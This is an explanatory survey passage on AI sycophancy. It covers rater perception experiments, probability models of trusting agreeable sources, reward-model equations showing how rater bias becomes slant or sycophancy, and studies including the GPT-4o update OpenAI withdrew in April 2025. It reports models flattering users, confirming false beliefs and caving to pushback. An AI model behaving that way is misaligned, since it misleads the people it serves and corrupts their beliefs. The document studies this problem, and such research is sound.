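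Ratings of sycophancy rose with the level of sycophancy in the replies, most sharply between affirmative and sycophantic replies. Trust and perceived competence were highest for neutral or affirmative replies and lower for critical and sycophantic ones. In Naveed and Fain's live chats, by contrast, participants did not trust a strongly sycophantic chatbot any less than the ordinary one.

One likely reason is that Yu and Rau's readers, like the outside readers in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, had no stake in the quarrel and knew from the questions what to look for. They also saw replies at several levels, so they could compare a flattering reply with a balanced one, whereas each of Naveed and Fain's participants used only one version of the chatbot. The most extreme replies were probably also cruder than any a user would see in ordinary conversation.

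In personal conflicts about relationships, even these readers found hyper-sycophantic replies warmer than sycophantic ones. In most other cases, they found replies less warm once the replies went beyond moderate support. A rater who scores replies for warmth in conversations about relationship conflicts could therefore reward the most extreme flattery.

### What a developer could ask of raters

Like Yu and Rau's readers, a paid annotator often compares two replies to someone else's prompt. That should make it fairly easy to spot flattery about a personal matter, such as the user's quarrel with a sister, because the annotator isn't involved. It helps less with a political answer, because the annotator may share the user's opinion about gun laws.

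Developers can tell annotators to mark down answers that agree too readily, but the banner experiment is a reason to treat the results with caution. People in that experiment rated the chatbot as less objective but did not reliably change their minds about what it had told them. Annotators might likewise learn to penalise compliments and enthusiastic agreement, yet still see a calmly worded answer as fair when it leaves out the other side. The reward model would then learn to penalise flattering language without penalising one-sided content.

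None of these experiments tested trained annotators, who may get detailed guidelines, worked examples and corrections over many weeks. Such training might change their judgement as well as their ratings. A developer could test this by having annotators rate equally one-sided answers for and against gun control, before and after training. If annotators who support gun control rate both answers lower by the same amount after training, they have become stricter, but the gap between the two ratings has not changed.

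## Models of how agreement passes for neutrality and enters training

Annotators who try hard to be fair may still favour the answer that agrees with them, because sensible reasoning leads them to it. Anyone who knows a subject should trust a source less when it gets the subject wrong. Maria and David both think they know something about gun laws, so each has some reason to distrust a chatbot that contradicts them. Simple probability models show how strongly this reasoning can push them towards agreeable answers, where it goes wrong, and what happens when a developer trains a model on the resulting judgements.

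### Trusting a source because it agrees

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, give the example of a newspaper that reports a successful cold-fusion experiment. A reader who thinks this very unlikely will conclude that the newspaper probably has poor information. She needn't be prejudiced to think so, because inaccurate sources contradict the truth more often than accurate ones do. If she is fairly sure of the truth, she should expect inaccurate sources to contradict her more often too. By the same reasoning, she should expect dishonest sources to contradict her more often than honest ones.

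Suppose Maria is 90% sure that a gun-storage law saves lives. She asks an unfamiliar source, which she thinks is equally likely to be honest or hostile to her side. An honest source reports the truth 90% of the time, while a hostile one has a 90% chance of saying the law doesn't save lives, whether or not it does.

An honest source will agree with Maria if the law saves lives and the source gets it right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), or if the law doesn't save lives and the source wrongly says it does (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). So she expects an honest source to agree with her 82% of the time and a hostile one 10% of the time. If the source agrees, her estimate of the chance that it is honest rises from 50% to 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.10), or 89%. If it disagrees, her estimate falls to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.90), or 17%.

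David is 90% sure of the opposite, and he worries about sources hostile to his own side. When the same source tells him that the law saves lives, the same calculation gives him 17%. Maria and David judge the source very differently after hearing the same sentence, yet neither has made a mistake in reasoning. At least one of them was far too sure about the law to begin with, but that is a different mistake from judging the source unfairly.

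This closely resembles the relative hostile media effect, and could also explain why supporters and opponents of the death penalty each thought the study supporting their own side was better. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that people often cite that experiment as evidence of a taste for agreeable information, although it fits rational updating equally well.

They then ask what a news outlet will do if its readers judge it this way. Suppose an excellent outlet always knows the truth and an ordinary one is right 90% of the time. A reader is 80% sure of some claim and never finds out whether it was true. She expects an excellent outlet to support the claim 80% of the time and an honest ordinary outlet to support it only 74% of the time, so an outlet that contradicts her seems slightly more likely to be ordinary. In the model's most informative equilibrium, ordinary outlets protect their reputation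 by misreporting about 23% of the findings that go against her belief. The news ends up slanted even though readers in the model want the truth and outlets want only to be thought accurate.

The slant shrinks when readers are likely to learn the truth later, or when a competitor might expose a false report. Weather and sports forecasters therefore have little scope to slant their reports. Someone who asks a chatbot about gun laws will probably never learn the answer for certain. A developer who keeps whichever version of the chatbot users find most trustworthy therefore has much the same incentive to slant as an ordinary news outlet.

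### The possibility of a flatterer

Maria's calculation left out the possibility that a source could be a flatterer, which repeats her view 95% of the time regardless of the truth. If she thinks the three kinds of source are equally likely, she should reason as follows.

| Kind of source | Before it answers | After it agrees | After it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 33% | 44% | 16% |
| Hostile | 33% | 5% | 80% |
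| Flattering | 33% | 51% | 4% |

She can still infer from agreement that the source is probably not hostile, but she can infer very little about whether it is honest, and the source is now most likely a flatterer. She would be right to conclude that the chatbot isn't biased against her, but not that it is fair.

Leaving out the flatterer also makes her too sure about the law. Agreement should raise her confidence from 90% to 98% if she considers only honest and hostile sources, but only to 94% if she also considers flatterers.

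People who learned to judge sources from newspapers and television, which can't tailor their coverage to one person, may have had little practice at suspecting flattery, so it would be understandable if they missed it in an AI system.

What a user infers from agreement or disagreement depends on which biases she suspects. Suppose Maria is sure that no commercial chatbot is set up to oppose her views, and wonders only whether this one is honest or flattering. If she starts at 50%, agreement now *lowers* the chance that it is honest to 46%, and disagreement raises it to 78%. The same rational user could treat a contradiction as a sign of bias on gun laws, where she expects opposition, and as a sign of honesty about a quarrel with her sister, where she mainly fears flattery. This would fit the puzzling finding of Cheng and colleagues that people who got a critical reply about a personal conflict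 called the AI objective about as often as people who got a sycophantic one.

### Telling rational trust from naive realism

A naive realist doesn't make this calculation. It would seem obvious to Maria that the law works and that something is wrong with a chatbot that denies it. Both accounts predict that agreeable chatbots will look unbiased, so the experiments by Rathje and colleagues don't show which account is right. Testing that requires a case where agreement carries no information about the source.

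Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, built such a case. He asked roughly 1,000 Americans factual questions with numerical answers, on topics including crime, refugees and gun laws. For each question, participants gave the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was above or below their number. The message came either from "True News", which was always right, or from "Fake News", which was always wrong. Participants had to judge which source had sent it.

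Since participants had just said that "above" and "below" were equally likely, a rational person could have learned nothing about the source from either message. But participants thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to be true news than messages that didn't. The difference was reliable for eight of the nine political topics, and Thaler found it again when he repeated the experiment a year later with new participants. Their trust in messages on neutral topics fell between the two. They even trusted false messages that reinforced their errors more than true messages that corrected them.

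So rational trust is only part of the explanation. As Thaler notes, Gentzkow and Shapiro's model doesn't predict any change of opinion after an uninformative message. But his results point to *motivated reasoning*, in which people lean towards what they would like to be true, and naive realism doesn't require that wish. Nine points is also small next to the gap between 89% and 17% in Maria's calculation. The two figures come from very different situations, one of them invented, but they suggest that ordinary inference could explain much of how people judge real chatbots.

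Researchers could adapt the design by telling users that a coin toss had decided which side the chatbot would argue for. Its choice of side would then be no evidence about its honesty, and a rational user should rate it as equally biased whichever way the coin fell. If users still saw more bias when the chatbot argued against them, they would be reacting to the conclusion itself. Researchers could also ask Maria what she thinks of David's verdict. If she is reasoning about probabilities and knows what David initially believed, she should understand why he distrusts her chatbot. Naive realism predicts that she will instead take his distrust as another sign of his bias.

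In the warning-label experiment, a banner saying that the chatbot "may" agree with people who are wrong made it seem only slightly less objective. If users had simply forgotten that a chatbot might flatter them, the reminder should have had a larger effect. This is some evidence that forgetting isn't the full explanation, but it isn't decisive, because many participants may have already allowed for that possibility.

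### When the evidence is chosen to fit the belief

When a chatbot supports its agreement with examples and studies, users may feel they are checking their view against the facts. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, by Batista and Griffiths, shows why this feeling can be mistaken even when every example is genuine.

Suppose 100 people each think it 70% likely that a law works. The model assumes that a person's chance of stating a view equals their confidence in it, so 70 say that the law works and 30 say that it doesn't. A chatbot then shows each person one piece of evidence, which supports their stated opinion four times out of five. Everyone takes the evidence at face value and updates correctly. Those who said that the law works become 80% sure of it on average, and those who said that it doesn't fall to 48%. The average over all 100 people is still exactly 70%.

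The average would be 70% whether or not the law works, because the chatbot's choice of evidence doesn't depend on the truth. If the law doesn't work and the chatbot samples evidence from the real world regardless of anyone's opinion, the average falls to 48%. Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that evidence sampled to fit a user's stated view leaves beliefs unchanged when averaged over the views that users might state. But any individual who keeps receiving such evidence for one view grows more and more certain of it. This happens even to unbiased users, as long as they think the evidence is a fair sample.

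They tested the idea on 557 people with a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Most people's first guesses are narrower, such as "goes up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, said how confident they were, and received another sequence from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. The instructed versions of the chatbot described below all gave sequences that followed the true rule, but they differed in how they chose them.

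| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To conflict with the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 |

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as people who used the ordinary chatbot. Users of the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as people whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses. Deliberate contradiction helped less than randomness, and its advantage over confirmation (14.1% against 8.4%) could be due to chance. When the chatbot was told to praise participants but given no instructions about sequences, 11.8% found the rule, so enthusiasm doesn't seem to have been the main problem.

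More people dropped out before giving a final confidence rating in the random condition (16.1%) than in the confirming one (1.8%), which may have slightly distorted the comparison. A number puzzle also differs from gun control, where people start with strong views and have reasons to keep them. The logic of selection still applies. "8, 10, 12" is a good example of even numbers, and a well-conducted study that found a benefit is a good study, but Maria learns little from either if the chatbot picked it because she would like it.

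Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether knowing about a chatbot's flattery would help users. They simulated 100-round conversations between a chatbot and a perfectly rational user who starts undecided. In each round, the user states a view and the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence. They counted how often the user became 99% sure of something false. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations with one that always flattered and could invent evidence. Restricting the chatbot to true facts made false certainty less common but did not eliminate it, because the chatbot could still choose which facts to mention.

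They also gave the user full knowledge of how a sycophantic chatbot works and let her estimate, as she went along, how sycophantic this one was. She went wrong less often, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot. Chandra and colleagues compare her to a judge who knows that a prosecutor picks evidence strategically but can still convict more often as a result. Allowing for sycophancy helps Maria, but it doesn't show her the evidence the chatbot left out.

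### A rater's preference as an equation

A naive realist and a rational rater who trusts agreeable sources have the same effect on training, because a developer records only which answer each one picks.

Most reward models rest on the *Bradley–Terry model*, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a score, and that the chance of a rater preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their scores. A version with an added term for agreement looks like this:

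P(A preferred to B) = σ(quality difference + *b* × agreement difference)

The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% for 0, 73% for 1 and 95% for 3. An answer's agreement is +1 if it takes the rater's side and −1 if it takes the other. The number *b* is how much the rater cares about agreement, perhaps without knowing it.

Suppose the answers are equally good and *b* is 0.5. The agreement difference is 2, so the total is 1, and the rater picks the agreeing answer 73% of the time. If the agreeing answer were one point worse in quality, it would still win half the comparisons. Without the agreement term, it would win only 27%.

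### One bias, two results

Suppose a developer hires annotators to compare answers about gun laws. Of these annotators, 70% favour stricter laws, and all have a *b* of 0.5. Supporters pick the answer in favour of stricter laws 73% of the time and opponents pick it 27% of the time, so it wins 59% of comparisons (0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.27). In a reward model fitted to these choices, a 59% win rate corresponds to a score difference of about 0.37. The model will therefore score the answer for stricter laws that much higher for everyone, including David.

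Suppose instead that the developer collects ratings from users whose questions reveal their own views. Maria picks the answer for stricter laws 73% of the time, and David picks the answer against them equally often. Because the prompt contains each user's opinion, the reward model learns to score the answer that agrees with that opinion 1 higher than the other.

With the same bias, then, the annotators teach the model a slant and the users teach it sycophancy. The sycophancy is the stronger effect, because no opposing raters cancel part of it out. (If users hid their opinions, the reward model couldn't tell Maria from David, and it would learn the majority's slant from them as well.)

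Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia make a similar prediction in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). Their *author-coupling conjecture*, which they haven't tested, is that there will be more sycophancy when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers than when somebody else does. They also mention a complication that the simple model leaves out. An annotator who disagrees with Maria may still prefer the reply that supports her because it seems kinder. In that case, independent annotators would also teach the model some sycophancy.

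### Why more raters of the same kind don't help

With 100 comparisons, the developer's estimate of the 59% could easily fall anywhere from 50% to 69%. With 10,000, it would fall between 58% and 60%. More raters reduce the random error but not the slant, so the developer becomes more certain of a misleading number.

The gap depends on the mix of annotators. If half of them had no opinion on guns and judged only quality, it would fall to about 0.19. With equal numbers of supporters and opponents, it would be zero, even though every annotator was as biased as before. But balancing the two sides doesn't reduce sycophancy. When users rate answers to their own questions, the gap stays at 1 whatever the mix of Marias and Davids, because the reward model has learned to favour the stance in the prompt. Shapira and colleagues likewise note that the bias can favour opposite answers to prompts with opposite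 stances on one topic.

The developer also can't easily spot the problem in the annotators' choices. A 59% win rate could come from a pool split 70/30, or from annotators with no political views who all thought the answer slightly better. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning, cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone can't reveal what types of annotator are in a pool. That requires rankings of three or more answers.

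According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), fitting one score to the preferences of people who disagree amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how well it would do, on average, against a randomly chosen rival. This rule tends to favour compromises that no group strongly dislikes over options that please a narrow majority.

In the example so far, the balanced answer, which takes neither side, comes second to the majority's favourite. That could change depending on what raters are like. Naveed and Fain's results suggested that people mind being contradicted more than they enjoy extra agreement. Suppose raters add 0.2 to the score of an answer that agrees with them and subtract 1 from one that disagrees. The balanced answer then beats the majority's favourite in 53% of comparisons among the annotators, because the minority marks that favourite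 down so heavily. Among users rating answers to their own questions, the balanced answer still loses, by 45% to 55%, because there is no minority in a conversation with one person.

### How optimisation enlarges the gap

With a reward gap of 0.37, a trained chatbot that merely copied the annotators would favour stricter laws in 59% of its answers. Training usually goes beyond copying. The developer looks for the model that earns the highest reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(β × reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where β represents how hard the developer optimises.

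The table shows how often a model would give the favoured answer if it began by giving each side's answer half the time.

| Optimisation strength (β) | Majority's side, gap of 0.37 | User's own side, gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 59% | 73% |
| 2 | 68% | 88% |
| 5 | 87% | 99% |

At a strength of 1 the model reproduces the raters' choices, but at 5 its output favors the majority's side 87% of the time, which is more lopsided than either the raters' choices or the split in their political views.

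Developers can get a similar effect without retraining by having the model write several answers and showing the user the one with the highest reward. If the answers are equally good apart from the side they take, even a tiny difference in reward between the sides means that an answer on the favoured side will be chosen whenever there is one. With four answers, each equally likely to take either side, the user will see the favoured side about 94% of the time.

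Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this. Training changes how common any measurable behaviour is by the covariance between that behaviour and e^(β × reward) among the original model's answers, divided by the average of e^(β × reward). A behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when answers that show it tend to have higher values of e^(β × reward). When optimisation is weak, agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Their paper is about agreement with users' false beliefs, but the theorem covers any measurable behaviour, including political slant.

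Average reward doesn't always predict what strong optimisation will favour. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while nine in ten corrections have a reward of 0 and the tenth has a reward of 3. Agreement has the higher average, and optimisation at a strength of 0.5 makes it more common. At a strength of 2, the few excellent corrections are favoured so heavily that agreement becomes rarer. Similarly, a few flattering answers with very high rewards could make agreement more common under strong optimisation even if corrections had the higher average.

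The theorem also implies that training has little to amplify in a model that rarely agrees with errors, but such agreement can still become common at high strength. With a gap of 1, a model that starts by agreeing with errors 1% of the time would do so about 3% of the time at a strength of 1 and 60% at a strength of 5.

### Whether real reward models favour agreement

To see how often this happens in practice, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a hint of the user's opinion, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models trained on human comparisons.

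The reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average reward than corrections on roughly 30–40% of prompts, so they favoured corrections most of the time. The gap in average reward predicted the effect of optimisation. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several answers from a different model, sycophancy rose with the number of candidates on prompts where the gap favoured agreement, and fell on the others. In the one pair of models compared, the model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than the version from before that training.

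The agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions, so they may have differed in tone as well as content. A reward model that scores confident, encouraging prose highly would show a gap even if agreement had no effect on its scores. The reward models were also small (7 billion parameters or fewer), and developers keep their own larger ones private. Most of the questions had known answers, such as whether muscle turns into fat. Nobody can infer from these how large the gap would be for gun control, where raters can't simply look up the answer.

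The proposed remedy has the same limitation. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. In the example of Maria and David, that penalty would be exactly 1, enough to cancel the gap. But it applies only to prompts in which the user is wrong, so someone has to identify those prompts, and on a question of values there may be no fact that makes the user wrong. It also requires a program that can detect agreement, which is hard when an answer agrees by leaving things out. And it wouldn't change the annotators' slant of 0.37, which favours the majority's side whoever is asking.

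### Where the models are too simple

All these calculations assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, but real reward models learn from a finite number of comparisons, and training stops short of the ideal solution. Raters also don't give each answer a fixed score. They sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because a different feature stands out in each comparison, and no set of scores can reproduce these cycles.

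Treating *b* as pure error is also a simplification. If most annotators favour the storage law because they have read the research, their preference for agreeable answers pushes the model towards the truth. A gap of 0.37 measures how far the raters' opinions moved the reward, but not whether they moved it in the wrong direction.

Sycophancy may not come mainly from a tendency to please users that models learned from raters. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic multiple-choice questions along with a claim that supported a wrong answer. The models often adopted the wrong answer when the claim came from the user, but did so far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source. When the user and such a source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers tended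 to follow the source. Telling the models that the user would see the answer, rather than only a private grader, also made little difference, which is hard to explain if sycophancy is aimed at winning the user's approval.

On this view, a sycophantic model gives too much weight to whatever it has just read, including the user's opinion. The user does have some special influence, since models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. Raters could have contributed to that influence, and they could also have taught models to be credulous in general, so the experiment doesn't rule out their feedback as a cause. But the experiment does mean that a developer who removed all of *b* from the preference data might still have a model that gives in to Maria.

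It also gives developers a reason to be careful about how they make models less agreeable. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. Half of these suggestions were correct, and were offered on questions the model had first got wrong, so the lower rate doesn't by itself make Opus the better model. When a trustworthy source made the suggestions instead, Opus accepted 27% of them and Sonnet 98%. A chatbot that resists Maria's opinions because it resists everything would also resist a good new study she brought to it.

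## Evidence from preference data and user ratings

In the example calculations for Maria and David, a rater choosing between two equally good answers picked the one that agreed with them 73% of the time. Researchers have found the same tendency in large collections of real choices and ratings, though it is usually weaker.

Preference data and user ratings rarely include reasons, so they seldom show whether raters chose an agreeable answer because they thought it was unbiased, enjoyed it, or thought it was correct. A developer who wants to change raters' choices needs to know the reason. Clearer instructions about fairness won't do much for raters who simply like agreement, and raters who believe a false claim need the facts more than instructions.

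### Which answers paid workers preferred

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful reply in each pair. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, writing quality, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views. They then fitted an equation to predict the workers' choices, similar to the equation with the agreement term but with a term for every feature. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs they had set aside, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

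Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people preferred, though not always the top one. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so a reply that differed from its rival only in agreeing with the user would be preferred at most about 56% of the time. Truthful replies also had an advantage.

A win rate of 56% corresponds to a score difference of about 0.24, compared with 1 in Maria's case. Training can still enlarge a difference that small. At an optimisation strength of 5, an even split would become 77% to 23%.

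The feature is also broader than sycophancy, because GPT-4 judged which reply better matched the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". A vegetarian recipe matches the preference of a user who asked for one, and few people would object to workers rewarding that.

In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write persuasive replies that agreed with a user who held them. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored these replies above a bare correction 95% of the time, probably because they were fuller as well as because they agreed with the user. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the correction usually scored higher. But on the hardest misconceptions, those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

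Crowdworkers without internet access compared the sycophantic replies with the explained corrections. They usually preferred the corrections too, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers were not the users whose misconceptions the replies flattered, so those who chose a sycophantic reply probably did so because they believed it, not because they enjoyed it. Either the reply persuaded them or they already shared the misconception, and only a record of their earlier beliefs could show which.

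The effect on training was mixed. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses, the chosen responses were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes about who wrote a poem and to adjust its feedback to whether the user liked an argument. It was already somewhat sycophantic before that stage, so earlier training had probably contributed.

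### When the user is right

A worker who prefers agreement when the user is right is not rewarding sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to account for this by using a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid, invalid, contested or something else, and to grade replies on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On a test set of 299 replies, the model agreed with the majority of three researchers 92% of the time.

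They applied it to three datasets. HH-RLHF asked crowdworkers to choose as if they had written the requests themselves. Chatbot Arena lets members of the public vote on answers from competing models. Community Alignment used annotators from five countries to study differences in values. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one.

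| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In many pairs, the two replies were equally agreeable. Among the rest, people preferred the more agreeable reply 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. These figures don't adjust for quality, so some agreeable replies may have won because they were better.

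Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate. This qualifies the idea that human feedback generally teaches models to flatter. But their conclusion fits Chatbot Arena less well, because the largest gap in the table is for invalid moral claims in the Chatbot Arena data. Raters also favoured validation more when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement.

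Chatbot Arena's users judge answers to their own questions, so the author-coupling conjecture would predict a large gap there. Comparing the datasets isn't a proper test of the conjecture, because they also differ in their questions, their instructions and the models that wrote the answers. The grader's opinions also matter. If it favoured gun control, it might class Maria's claim as valid and David's as invalid, and then treat agreement with Maria as appropriate.

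A preference for agreement can be weak on average but strong on particular prompts. Shapira and colleagues found that public reward models favoured agreement with a false claim on only a minority of prompts. They did so slightly more often when the user had challenged the AI's answer than when the user had tentatively suggested an answer.

### Agreement without human raters

Shapira and colleagues see their results as a reason to rely less on human preferences and more on explicit rules or feedback from other models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that this approach can also reward agreement. They had Claude Opus write scoring rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded replies to users that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric rewarded replies that avoided contentious corrections even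 when the user had the facts wrong.

The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model with 20 such rubrics, and other copies with rubrics that put the opposite value first. The copies trained with the supportive rubrics agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for the others, and the difference went in the same direction for all 20 values. However, the researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. When they picked 20 values at random, the differences went in both directions.

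*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the choice of "teacher" model, which generates the preference data, can make the trained model more likely to abandon correct answers when a user objects. So a sycophantic model is not, by itself, evidence that human raters mistook agreement for fairness.

### Raters' own politics and identity

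Most of these comparisons are between an answer and the *user's* views. To find out whether annotators favour answers that match their own views, researchers need information about the annotators.

Research on offensive language suggests that raters' politics and beliefs affect the labels they give. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Maarten Sap and colleagues asked people of varied politics and backgrounds to rate how toxic posts were. More conservative participants, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic but more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A content filter trained on such labels would therefore depend on who the annotators were. But the participants were judging offensiveness, and people can disagree about that without thinking that anyone has been unfair to their side.

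The PRISM dataset, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, is closer to how chatbots are trained. It covers 1,500 people from 75 countries who held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models, many of them about values or controversial subjects. Because it links each person's ratings to a detailed profile, researchers can compare what different groups prefer. These comparisons can show that two people like different answers, but not whether either thought the answer they disliked was biased.

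The small gap in Community Alignment isn't enough to show that a more international group of annotators is less easily won over by agreement, because the datasets also differ in which examples annotators see and what the instructions ask them to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative groups, but they say the result depends on those factors too.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

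In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April) and gave more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May).

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thought the user ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, but did not estimate by how much.

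Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of the release evaluations measured. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

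OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI had monitored user feedback, among other things, over the weekend, so user feedback helped reveal the problem as well as cause it.

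The episode is good evidence that users' approval can push a widely used model towards agreement, but much weaker evidence about perceived bias. OpenAI describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. People could have enjoyed that, or thought the model had understood their situation correctly, without considering whether it was impartial.

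OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, and to hold back a model for its behaviour even if users rated it well. It also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to offer more personalisation, but personalisation could work against the other measures. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of an invented user just before that user's question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the models seem to have responded to what they knew about the user.

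### Sycophancy in requests for advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) estimates how often Claude is sycophantic when people seek such guidance. The researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

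In relationship conversations, Claude gets only one side of the story, and users pushed back in 21% of them, versus an average of 15% in other areas. Pushback seems to make Claude more sycophantic, since it was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations where users pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't.

The figure for spirituality is harder to interpret. The grader looked for signs such as a willingness to push back and hold a position when challenged. But someone who talks about their faith may not be making a claim that evidence could correct, so a grader of this kind might count ordinary respect as sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put claims based on religion or values in a separate category for this reason.

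Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship problems. A separate copy of Claude graded the replies by how well they followed Anthropic's written principles, so users' approval played no part in that step. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship advice, though other changes between the two models may have contributed. The study doesn't include users' ratings, so it can't show whether people preferred the sycophantic replies.

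### How users rated harmful agreement

An earlier study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), does include ratings. The researchers looked for conversations with Claude that had *disempowerment potential*, meaning they could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. For false beliefs, the most common cause was sycophantic validation, in which Claude confirmed a user's speculation with replies such as "CONFIRMED". Severe cases were rare, at roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs.

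The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three kinds of harm.

When users appeared to have acted on the conversation, ratings fell below average if they had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. Some of these users had sent messages that Claude drafted, and regretted it. But people who had come to hold false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Some of them told Claude that it had opened their eyes, which suggests that they valued the conversation because they thought it was true. These comments are some of the best evidence in these records about why users reward agreement.

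How the researchers identified these cases may exaggerate the contrast, however. They often recognised harmful actions by the user's regret, and an unhappy user is likely to leave a low rating. They recognised false beliefs partly by expressions of gratitude or sudden understanding, which tend to accompany high ratings. Still, the result is a reason for caution about using long-term satisfaction as a remedy. Satisfaction measured later would reflect Maria's regret over a message to her sister, but it would not reveal a false belief about her sister that she never came to doubt.

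The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less agreeable Claude. Someone in a crisis might be grateful for any help. Anthropic adds that people who leave ratings may not be typical users, and that they probably rate the conversations they find especially good or bad.

A developer's reward model does not necessarily reflect its users' preferences. In the same study, the researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. Selecting the answers that a standard Anthropic reward model scored highest did not make disempowering replies much more or less common. Anthropic had trained this reward model to score answers for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset the users' preference but did not reverse it.

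### Users who notice and object

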